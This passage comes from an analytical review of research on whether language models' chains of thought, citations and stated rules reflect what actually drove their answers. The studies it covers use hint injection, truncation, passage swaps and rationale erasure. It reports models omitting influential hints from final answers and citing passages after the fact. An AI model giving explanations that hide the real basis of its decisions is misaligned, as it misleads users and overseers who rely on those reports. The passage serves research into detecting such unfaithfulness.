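Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the runs. The share of these cases in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the figures for the two earlier models do not describe reasoning models in general. The rates are also uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with people, agreement between classifiers fell almost to the level of chance.

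Young's keyword count found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence internally and suppress it in their outputs. A keyword count cannot establish this, because a chain may mention a hint while checking an answer that the model reached some other way, and final answers may omit it because they are short. But the lower figure is the relevant one for a user who receives a removal notice, because that user sees the final answer.

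Zaman and Srivastava object to calling these omissions unfaithful. A paragraph cannot report everything in a large computation, so a chain that leaves out the hint may only be incomplete. They tested three small models, and in every setting at least 80 percent of the chains failed the hint test. When they replaced each failed chain with three dots, more than 20 percent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 percent changed in one. Some chains that omitted the hint had therefore still influenced the answer.

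They also drew 128 answers to each question and asked how likely it was that at least one of k answers would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the questions

Here n is the number of answers that switched to the hinted one, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With the professor hint and k = 16, the result was close to 0.9 for a Gemma model and below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the hint was a line of metadata or a black square beside the suggested answer, drawing more answers made little difference.

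Some of the rise comes from sampling more answers, because a model that mentions the hint in 13 percent of its answers will do so at least once in 16 tries about 89 percent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava rely instead on the contrast between types of hint. By their own reasoning, though, chains that still omit the metadata after 16 tries are unfaithful, not just incomplete.

The distinction between an incomplete explanation and a false one also matters less for a cited principle than for an exam question. Suppose a tester adds the line "A senior moderator has flagged this post" to a borderline case, the verdict switches from KEEP to REMOVE, and the notice cites only Rule 3. The notice may be incomplete rather than false, but it omits the reason that decided the case. A lender's notice with the same gap would leave out a principal reason for the refusal.

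### Cutting and editing the reasoning

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and uses it as input when writing the answer, so a tester can erase the chain, including any rule, legal authority or moral principle it names. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampling 100 chains for each question.

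They cut each chain after every sentence and asked for an answer from the part that remained. In other runs they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there, reworded the chain, or replaced it with strings of dots. Cutting comes closest to comprehensiveness, but they recorded whether the answer changed, not how far its probability fell. Averaging over the cutting points gives an area over the curve, as in AOPC. This area is near 0 when the model gives the same final answer no matter how little of the chain it has. The table shows five of the eight tasks.

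| Task | Area over the curve, chain cut | Area over the curve, mistake added | Accuracy without a chain (%) | Accuracy with a chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

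The chain changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra and less than 10 percent of the time on the school science tasks. How much the model depended on the chain had little to do with whether the chain helped. On LogiQA, for example, the model depended on it heavily but gained about one point of accuracy. Replacing the chain with dots did not raise accuracy, and reworded chains worked about as well as the originals, which suggests that the benefit of a chain comes from its content. Larger models depended less on their chains on most of the tasks.

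A low score here is ambiguous. The moderation model might decide on REMOVE because of Rule 3 while reading the post, and then give that reason in its chain. Cutting the chain would not change the decision, even though the explanation is true. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the decision can be faithful, and they offer each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. Their school science results are ambiguous in this way because the model could answer most of those questions without reasoning.

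### Erasing the cited passage

Systems that fetch documents put the cited passage in the prompt, where a tester can change it, just as the moderation prompt contains Rule 3. But some of these systems write the whole answer first and then look for supporting documents. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, since a document retrieved after the answer was written cannot have contributed to it. If a platform let a model decide and then searched its policy for a matching rule, its citations would be unfaithful for the same reason.

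For systems that write the answer and the citations together, Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation requires the document to have had a causal effect on the statement. They derive two testable conditions from it:

- If a tester alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or arrive at it in another way, from different evidence or from memory.
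- If a tester adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

The condition about altered information is too lenient as it stands, because a model that repeats its old statement may have used memory all along or turned to it only after the edit, and its output is the same either way. *Cited but Unused* (2026) makes the condition stricter with a swap test. The tester finds a value that appears in both the answer and the fetched passages, changes it to a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and runs the model again. The claim came from the passages if the model reports the false value, and from memory if it repeats the original. The tester discards cases in which the model gives neither value or both, and excludes those in which the value appears in the question.

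The swap test shows what a model does when its memory and the passages conflict. A model may have read a date in a passage that matched what it learned in training, and gone against the passage only once the two differed. Because the tester changes every passage, the test also cannot show whether the answer depended on the passage the model cited or on another with the same value. Studying the model's internal workings might show this, and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses that approach to examine how models generate citations.

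Wallat and colleagues tested the condition about irrelevant material. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, and gave it real users' questions with five passages each. From each answer they took a short statement that carried a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a document that did not support it, and ran the model again. The new answer contained the statement in 63 to 70 percent of cases. Among those cases, the model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time when it was a random document, 57 percent when it was a relevant document that the first answer had not cited, and 55 percent when the first answer had cited it for something else.

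The paper reports that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a few matching words are often enough to get a citation from this model. It does not show where the answers came from, because the original document was usually still in the prompt and the model may have used it both times.

### A control for planted words

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

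They added the control that the earlier experiment lacked. A model might have cited the altered passage anyway, so they subtract the rate at which it does so without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

The control rate, measured with nothing planted, is zero for a fetched passage that the original answer did not cite, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt and the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. For passages from unrelated questions, the control rate was 0.2 percent over 7,625 records. For passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, it was 100 percent. Khan and Bhuyan's raw rates for this last group were between 79 and 90 percent, which is below the control rate even though it looks like widespread post-rationalization. When they counted only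 citations attached to the claim they had copied from, the attributable rate was between 10.6 and 19.7 percent.

The table gives the attributable rates, in percent, for words planted in uncited passages. The three models on the right started as copies of the model in the base column.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
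| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The first three sets of questions draw on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers. The rate depends on the material, so a figure from one collection does not describe the model in general.

The control does not explain why these rates are so far below Wallat and colleagues' 57 percent, because it is zero for uncited passages. Part of the gap arises because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the statement, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers. If Wallat and colleagues had also counted all answers, their rate would still have been about 36 to 40 percent, even if none of the added answers had cited the altered document. The two studies also used different models, prompts and ways of choosing the planted words, and nobody has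 separated their effects.

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds that its final answer matches a reference. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether learning to answer correctly also makes citations more faithful, and found no sign that it does. Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no statistically significant difference from the base model on any of the four sets of questions. R-Search had a higher rate than the base model on all four, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, but not a change of 2 or 3 points.

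The result is plausible because these rewards do not depend on which passage the model cites. The setting was restricted, though, since agents that had learned to search over several turns received five fixed passages and had to answer at once. Search-R1 declined 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions and the base model declined 37 percent, so the two rates for that set come from different selections of questions. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it does not include a version trained on the same data by other means.

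Khan and Bhuyan themselves raise the most serious doubt about the test. After the planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the claim, and the prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages, so citing the cartoon summary could count as following that instruction. This reading is plausible in the Ledger case, since the summary is about the Joker and now includes the words "Heath Ledger plays the". They did not check by hand how many cases fit this reading.

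### Training a model to cite what it used

Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing a model in training whenever its citation follows planted words. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, had already built a reward for citations from erasure. It applies to a model that answers questions about a long document and cites numbered sentences after each statement. C is the whole document, E is the set of cited sentences, C∖E is everything else, and r is the statement. The reward has two parts:

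probability drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C∖E)

probability hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. The hold is sufficiency on the same scale with the sign reversed, so that a higher value is better for both. Logarithms suit this task because a statement's probability is the product of the probabilities of its many word pieces, and is usually tiny. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 counts as much as one from 0.8 to 0.4.

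When Chuang and colleagues add the two parts, the term for the whole document appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C∖E)

The reward compares how likely the statement is given only the cited text with how likely it is given everything except the cited text. In the Whitlock post, the probability of REMOVE was 0.92 on the full post, 0.21 without the address and 0.60 with only the address. In natural logarithms, the drop for the address is 1.48 and the hold is −0.43. They add up to 1.05, the logarithm of 0.60 ÷ 0.21.

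Cancelling saves one run of the model per statement, but the sum no longer shows which property a citation has. In an invented example, passage A gives a statement a probability of 0.50 alone and 0.10 when erased, and passage B gives 0.90 alone and 0.18 when erased. Both passages get the same reward because both ratios are 5, although B alone is nearly enough and A is not. The reward handles duplicate reasons well. If either of two passages would support the statement equally well, citing one gets no reward, but citing both gets a high reward.

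Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the model wrote its answer, then produced ten candidate citations for each statement, and the program kept the one with the highest reward. They also built training pairs from about 2,000 questions, matching each answer's original citations with better ones for the same answer, and trained the model to prefer the better ones. In both cases the statement came first, so the reward affected which sources the model reported rather than how it used them, which is the right target for making citations faithful.

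On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of long documents, the average F1 score for citations rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with best-of-N sampling, to 77.9 with training, and to 79.1 with both. F1 combines the share of statements that the cited text supports with the share of citations that are relevant. On HotpotQA, one of the five datasets, ranking candidates by the drop alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, ranking by the hold alone raised it to 67.0, and ranking by both raised it to 68.8. Answer accuracy hardly changed.

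GPT-4o, another language model, judged whether each citation supported its statement, so the gains are in support. They show that the passages a statement depends on tend to support it, at least when the answer has to come from a long document. They do not measure how often the model still post-rationalizes. If the model could have written a statement from memory, erasing any passage barely lowers the statement's probability, so every candidate citation earns a small reward, and best-of-N sampling still keeps the one with the highest reward.

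The reward also favored longer citations. The highest-scoring citations were slightly longer than the originals. Training a model directly on them lengthened its citations to an average of 152.9 word pieces and lowered its F1 on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs, which raised F1 to 71.5.

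### A reward for depending on reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried to reward a model for depending on its chain of thought, and the reward seems to have tracked the format of the reasoning more than its content. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. This is closer to KEEP or REMOVE than an exam question is, because doing nothing is a real decision and usually the right one. Speaking was correct at about 13 percent of the decision points. The reward was

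r = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where the bracket is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, and dep is 1 if cutting the chain partway changes the decision.

Mendi and Bent found that cutting the untrained model's chains of thought in half changed 27.7 percent of its decisions, and replacing them with neutral text of the same length changed 40.3 percent. By Lanham and colleagues' method, the first result would be evidence that the model uses its reasoning. But disturbing the chain pushes the model towards its default of speaking, whatever the chain contains. With its reasoning mode switched off, the model spoke at 98.9 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2 percent with reasoning.

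Keeping half of the real reasoning preserved decisions 12.6 points more often than neutral text did, and this difference is the paper's estimate of what the content contributes. The effect is modest but statistically reliable. After training with the dependence reward, three runs gave differences of 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points, all below the untrained model's. Training for correct decisions alone gave 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0. Runs of the same method varied so much that comparing a single run of each could have made either reward look better.

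Mendi and Bent suggest that a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of some reasoning, without depending more on its content. Their experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out others. The reward may also have had little effect of any kind, because in about 15 of every 16 groups of sampled decisions in the original setup, every decision earned the same reward, and this training method learns nothing from such groups.

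In this setting, the model gave its decision a probability close to 1 whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted, so a metric that scores each reasoning step by how much it raises the answer's probability gave values near zero. A comprehensiveness score could fail in the same way when a model is confident in a REMOVE decision.

Training did change the reasons the model stated. Mendi and Bent sorted them into five types, such as correcting a factual error or supplying data, and compared them with the type the conversation called for. The two matched in 37.8 percent of cases before training, 42.5 percent after training for correct decisions, and 47.4 percent with the dependence bonus. Giving the right kind of reason more often makes an explanation more plausible, but training had not made the decision depend more on the reasoning. The percentages are also uncertain, because when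 two people sorted 120 of the model's reasoning chains into the same five types or "none", they chose the same label for only 38.3 percent of them.

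## Scores for moral rationales in hate speech and human rights cases, 2021 to 2026

Researchers have also computed the two scores on tasks that ask a model for a moral or legal judgement, unlike the tasks in the ERASER datasets. The rationale is again part of the input, but the erased words or paragraphs are morally or legally relevant.

### Highlighted words in hateful posts

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority determined the final label. For hateful and offensive posts, two or three workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted between five and six words on average, in posts that averaged 23 words. The workers agreed only moderately on the labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where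 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Mathew and colleagues trained several classifiers and took the five top-ranked words in each post as the model's rationale. The table shows some of the results. CNN-GRU is an older and smaller network than BERT. The last two rows are for a BERT model that also learned to direct its attention to the words people had highlighted.

| Classifier and ranking of words | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
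|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-GRU, LIME | 0.627 | 0.316 | −0.082 |
| BERT, attention | 0.690 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.690 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT trained on highlights, attention | 0.698 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT trained on highlights, LIME | 0.698 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

The most accurate classifier had the worst sufficiency score when attention was used to select the words, and the best comprehensiveness score when LIME was used. Its decisions were the same in both cases, so the scores depend on the selection method as well as the classifier. CNN-GRU had the best sufficiency score, although it was seven points less accurate than the most accurate classifier.

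Mathew and colleagues write that giving the human highlights more weight in training improved sufficiency and reduced comprehensiveness. But in their table, BERT trained on highlights has a worse sufficiency score than ordinary BERT when attention is used to explain the predictions.

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, supervised attention more successfully on the same posts. Their main measure of plausibility, or agreement with people, counts a highlight as a match if the words it shares with the human highlight make up more than half of all the words in either. Ordinary BERT scored 0.130 on this measure and their model scored 0.539. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013. Comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are erased, was 0.417, slightly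 below ordinary BERT's 0.447.

### Paragraphs in human rights cases

*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) used about 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, each of which sets out the facts in numbered paragraphs. From these paragraphs, a model had to predict which of 40 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant claimed the state had violated, and select the paragraphs that supported its prediction. The input does not include the text of the articles, so a tester can erase the facts but not the article the model predicts.

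The reference rationales came from two sources. For every case, a program collected the judges' references to particular facts in their rulings ("See paragraphs 2 and 4"). A legal expert also marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases. The expert found that the judges' references left out some supporting facts and included other facts for technical reasons, such as a note that a national court had rejected the applicant's allegations.

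The models selected about 30 percent of the paragraphs. Chalkidis and colleagues compared several training constraints, including an adaptation of Yu and colleagues' comprehensiveness condition and a new one called singularity. Singularity requires the selected paragraphs to predict the articles better than a random selection. F1 in the table combines the share of predicted articles that were correct with the share of correct articles that the model found.

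| Training constraint | F1, all paragraphs | F1, selected paragraphs only | F1, remaining paragraphs only | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit only | 73.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 0.063 | 0.181 |
| Length limit and Yu and colleagues' condition | 72.8 | 68.1 | 59.0 | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| Length limit and singularity | 72.8 | 70.5 | 55.9 | 0.040 | 0.204 |
| Training on the judges' references | 73.1 | 69.2 | 56.7 | 0.053 | 0.191 |

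All four models were about equally accurate on the full text, so accuracy did not show which one selected the paragraphs it depended on. Singularity had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Each figure is an average over five training runs, but the table gives the spread only for F1, where it reached 6.6 points for the remaining paragraphs. Differences of a few hundredths between sufficiency or comprehensiveness scores may therefore be partly chance.

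Adding Yu and colleagues' condition slightly lowered the comprehensiveness score, which it was meant to raise. This is probably because the training also taught the network to predict the articles from the paragraphs it had not selected, so it became better at predicting them without the selected ones.

Chalkidis and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct articles, whereas the ERASER scores track the probability of whatever the model predicted. When the model names the wrong article, their scores therefore do not test its reason for naming it. They also removed paragraphs only after a layer of the network had mixed information between them. They acknowledge that some information probably leaked, so the selected paragraphs may contain information from the removed ones, which would make the selection look more sufficient than it is.

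### Moral rationales in Brazilian comments

In *HateXplain*, people highlighted words that justify a label, but those words do not name a principle. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) added a principle. It used 7,000 Portuguese comments on the Instagram posts of six Brazilian politicians from the second half of 2019. Half were offensive, and the paper treats offensive comments as hate speech.

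Two annotators labelled the comments using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral judgement into five domains, each pairing a virtue with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. An annotator could give a comment up to three moral labels and marked the shortest span of text that justified each. In a comment that reads, in translation, "Celebrating the death of millions of Jews? Stupid, disgusting", the question is labelled as authority and subversion, "disgusting" as purity and degradation, and "stupid" as care and harm.

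The annotators agreed well on the most prominent moral label, with a weighted kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.811, and less well on the second and third, at 0.671 and 0.612. The weighting treats some disagreements as smaller than others, which assumes that the categories have an order, and moral foundations do not obviously have one. On 306 of the 3,500 hateful comments, the two annotators shared no moral label. For training, the researchers used only the first annotator's spans.

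Their method, Supervised Moral Rationale Attention (SMRA), adapts the one that Eilertsen and colleagues had used. It adds a second term to the usual training objective:

total loss = classification loss + α × alignment loss

alignment loss = (1/L) × Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

L is the number of words or word pieces in the comment, and rᵢ is 1 if the annotator marked word i and 0 if not. The classifier bases its decision on a summary position at the start of the text, and aᵢ is the share of that position's attention that goes to word i. Since the shares add up to 1, the alignment loss can never reach zero for a comment with several marked words. It is lowest when the marked words split all the attention equally, so that each of four marked words gets 0.25.

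α sets the strength of the second term. Vargas and colleagues report an attention weight of 0.001, while Eilertsen and colleagues set α to 10. If the two numbers play the same role, the moral version pushed the model's attention far more gently, and small effects are what one would expect.

Vargas and colleagues applied the method to BERTimbau, a version of BERT trained on Portuguese. On the hate speech task, accuracy rose from 0.9029 to 0.9114. Their text gives the gain as 0.0004, but their table shows a gain of 0.0085, or about six more comments classified correctly in a test set of 700. Word-level overlap with the annotator's spans rose from 0.8455 to 0.8958. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.1733 to 0.1530, and the sufficiency score fell from 0.0657 to 0.0426.

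### Two readings of the same changes

Vargas and colleagues interpret the drops in sufficiency and comprehensiveness as a sign that the explanations are more concise and still faithful. By the usual convention the results are mixed, because a lower sufficiency score is better but a lower comprehensiveness score is worse.

Shorter rationales could explain the fall in comprehensiveness, because erasing fewer words usually lowers the probability by less, even if the model relies on each word as much as before. But keeping fewer words usually makes the sufficiency score worse, so its improvement here is a real achievement if the rationales did become shorter. Vargas and colleagues infer from the scores that they did, but their results table does not give the length of the rationales before and after training.

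Repetition is another possible explanation, as with the personal attacks that Carton and colleagues studied, because an angry comment about a politician often contains several insults.

The paper's other results make it hard to settle on a single interpretation. The researchers also trained a multilingual BERT, and trained both models on a second task, naming the moral foundations in a comment.

| Model and task | Comprehensiveness without → with SMRA | Sufficiency without → with SMRA | By the usual convention |
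|---|---|---|---|
| BERTimbau, hate speech | 0.1733 → 0.1530 | 0.0657 → 0.0426 | worse, better |
| Multilingual BERT, hate speech | 0.0113 → 0.0235 | 0.1381 → 0.1376 | better, barely better |
| BERTimbau, moral foundations | 0.8452 → 0.9062 | 0.0549 → 0.0562 | better, barely worse |
| Multilingual BERT, moral foundations | 0.6422 → 0.6301 | 0.0848 → 0.0995 | worse, worse |

The four rows show every combination of better and worse scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The largest change is a gain of 0.0610 in comprehensiveness when BERTimbau is used to identify moral foundations, three times the size of the drop on hate speech. If lower comprehensiveness meant more concise explanations, this gain would mean longer ones.

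A model can also score high on plausibility while classifying poorly. Multilingual BERT was right about hate speech only 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, yet before any supervision its highlights overlapped with the annotator's spans more than BERTimbau's did (0.8832 against 0.8455).

Vargas and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs, so it is unclear from their figures whether a change of 0.02 is more than chance. Results from Eilertsen and colleagues allow a rough comparison. They trained BERTimbau on the same 7,000 comments with five random seeds, using spans that justified the hate label instead of a moral one. Comprehensiveness was 0.454 with a standard deviation of 0.114, and sufficiency was −0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.016. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is about 1.4 times that of a single run. The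 drop in comprehensiveness that Vargas and colleagues report is therefore about an eighth of the typical difference between two runs, and the drop in sufficiency is about equal to it. SMRA may vary less from run to run, since its comprehensiveness is much lower. Still, the fall in comprehensiveness is too small to support either reading, and the fall in sufficiency is weak evidence of a gain.

The two papers also disagree about what a negative sufficiency score means, although Vargas is an author of both. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that the model is more confident with the highlighted words alone because the rest of the comment no longer interferes. Vargas and colleagues treat the same −0.036 as a sign of an inconsistent link between explanation and decision, and count it against the earlier method. By the ERASER convention, −0.036 is better than SMRA's 0.0426, and it would be slightly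 better even if the ideal were exactly zero.

Comparing the two methods' scores directly is risky. Without supervision, BERTimbau's highlights match the annotated ones at a rate of 0.7612 in the later paper and 0 in the earlier one. The spans differ between the papers, but a gap that wide suggests that the researchers also turned attention into highlights differently.

### Do language models name the right principle?

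A classifier like BERTimbau can only choose among fixed labels, but a language model can state a moral principle in words. In *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) tested whether the stated principle matches the one people see. Their dataset has 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, each labeled for hate speech and up to three moral categories, with the words that show each category marked. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a version of GPT-4o to say whether each tweet was hate speech, name the moral category and quote the words that showed it.

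F1 for hate speech ranged from 0.609 to 0.836 across 24 combinations of model, language and prompt. For moral categories it ranged from 0.183 to 0.440, even with lenient scoring that accepted any label the annotator had given. According to the abstract, the moral scores are below 0.35, but five of the 24 are higher.

The models also quoted different words than the annotators marked. On the Portuguese tweets, the words that a model and an annotator both marked made up 10 to 34 percent of all the words that either marked, compared with 55 to 63 percent for two human annotators. A more lenient version of the measure, which compares the model's quotation with the closest human span, reached 57 percent. The other three languages had one annotator each, so agreement between people can't be measured there.

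These results measure plausibility, and Trager and colleagues ran no erasure tests. A model that names betrayal where the annotator chose cheating may have decided on grounds of betrayal, while one that names the annotator's category may have added it after deciding. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may match people better.

Vargas and colleagues came closer to removing a principle when they prompted GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model of the same size about the Brazilian comments. In one experiment, they deleted the description of the moral foundations and the detailed instructions from the prompt. GPT-4o-mini then did 34 percent worse at naming the moral category, and Llama did 36 percent worse. Performance on the hate speech decisions changed far less, improving by 2 percent for GPT-4o-mini and worsening by 6 percent for Llama. The moral vocabulary in the prompt therefore affected the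 stated reason much more than the verdict, but the experiment measured overall performance, which can stay level while individual decisions change, and the models probably knew the theory from training.

### Depending on a word without applying the principle

A high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score show that the decision depended on certain words, but not that the model applied the principle an annotator assigned to those words.

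Mathew and colleagues collected posts by searching for words on a list. The three content words that workers highlighted most often in hateful posts, two slurs and a word for Muslims, appeared in 30 percent of those posts. A classifier can learn from such data that a particular slur goes with the label "hate", just as it might learn that "refund" goes with complaints, without learning why the slur is wrong. Mathew and colleagues point out that members of the group targeted by one slur also use a form of it with each other every day.

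Suppose two invented moderation models remove a post that insults a neighbor with an ethnic slur, and both give the reason that the post degrades an ethnic group. The table shows the probability of REMOVE.

| Post | Model that reacts to the slur | Model that applies the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Insults a neighbor with the slur | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same post with the slur erased | 0.10 | 0.10 |
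| Only the slur kept | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| A man reports that a stranger called him the slur | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Calls the same ethnic group vermin, without the slur | 0.12 | 0.94 |

On the first post, the slur has a comprehensiveness of 0.85 and a sufficiency of 0.02 for both models, both excellent scores. The models differ only on the last two posts, where the presence of the slur doesn't match whether the post violates the principle. The model that reacts to the slur removes the post by the man the slur was aimed at and leaves up the post about vermin.

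In an example from Eilertsen and colleagues, their model put 99 percent of its attention on a reclaimed slur in a friendly post and still correctly classified the post as inoffensive. They suggest that supervised attention may help a model tell hostile uses from friendly ones. The attention weights cannot confirm that, because the same word would be highlighted if the model had called the post hateful.

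SMRA's hate speech task has this limit because it never uses the names of the moral foundations. The alignment loss depends only on whether an annotator marked a word, and the model's output is either hate or not hate. Swapping every harm label in the dataset with every degradation label would not change the trained model or either of its scores. The foundations also add almost no information to the hate label, because only one of the 3,500 hateful comments had no moral category.

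In the second task the model does have to name the moral foundation, and BERTimbau's comprehensiveness of 0.9062 shows that its answers depended heavily on the highlighted words. It could still have learned only to match single words to foundations, such as "disgusting" to degradation and "stupid" to harm. Testing for that requires comments that use "disgusting" about a meal, or that describe a defilement in neutral words.

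The human rights models made a similar mistake with whole paragraphs. Chalkidis and colleagues read the paragraphs the models selected and found that the models treated references to health problems and medical examinations as support for a claim under Article 3, which prohibits torture, even when the case contained no concrete evidence of ill-treatment. These references help with prediction because torture cases often mention medical examinations. Erasing such a paragraph would lower the model's probability for Article 3, so the comprehensiveness score would correctly reflect the model's reliance on it. A lawyer would still reject the paragraph as a reason, because a visit to a doctor is not evidence of torture.

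## Testing the named rule itself, 2026

The human rights classifiers from 2021 never received the text of the Convention, so a tester could erase facts from a case but not the article that the model named. A language model can receive the article's name in its prompt, where a tester can replace it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, did this with seven open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted each model to reason step by step, name the legal authority it relied on, and end with a verdict. They then changed the authority, kept the case the same, and checked whether the verdict changed.

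They used four kinds of legal text, with 30 cases per model for each pair of authorities:

- **Human rights.** The model reads the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and decides whether the state violated Article 8 (private and family life). In the second run, the question names Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment).
- **Supreme Court.** The model reads the start of a US Supreme Court opinion and decides whether the case is about criminal procedure. In the second run, the question is about economic activity.
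- **Contracts.** The model reads a non-disclosure agreement and decides whether it contains a clause on giving notice of legally compelled disclosure. In the second run, the clause is a ban on solicitation.
- **Precedents.** The model reads an excerpt from a US court decision that cites an earlier case and picks the earlier case's holding (the legal point it stands for) from five options. In the second run, the name of the earlier case is "Doe v. Roe".

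The models named the right authority in 66.7 to 100 percent of their answers, but the check only searches the reasoning for the authority that the question had already mentioned. A model could pass by restating the question in its first sentence, and most did. A moderation model that has to pick Rule 3 out of five rules has a harder task.

The table shows how often, in percent, the verdict changed when the authority changed. Legal-Δ is a model trained for legal reasoning that the researchers had to rebuild from published parts.

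| Model | Human rights | Supreme Court | Contracts | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0 | 30.0 | 48.3 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7 | 60.0 | 43.3 | 8.3 |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 33.3 | 70.0 | 43.3 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.0 | 76.7 | not run | not run |

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a model's naming an authority is a poor guide to whether its verdict depends on that authority. They are probably right, but most of the figures in this table are weak evidence for the conclusion, because even a perfect model would not score 100 percent.

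### How often the verdict ought to change

Replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changes the question. If the facts violate neither article, a model that answers "no violation" both times is right both times, so its unchanged verdict is not evidence that it ignored the article.

The right answer differs between the two clauses in only 12 of the 30 contracts, so a perfect model would change its verdict 40 percent of the time. The six models changed theirs 43.3 to 50.0 percent of the time, but a rate near 40 percent can hide errors on individual contracts. Qwen3-8B changed 13 verdicts. Eight were among the 12 contracts where the answer should have changed, so it missed four necessary changes. The other five were among the 18 where the answer should have stayed the same. Gemma-3-12B and Legal-Δ have the same counts.

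For the human rights and Supreme Court tasks, Sadhu and colleagues drew new samples in which the right answer always differs between the two authorities. A model that followed the authority and never made a mistake would change every verdict. Real models also misjudge cases, and when a model gets exactly one of the two questions wrong, its verdicts match. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time on each question and its mistakes are independent. Its verdicts differ when it gets both questions right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), or 68 percent of the time.

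The table applies this arithmetic to the accuracy that each model reached on the original samples. All figures are percentages.

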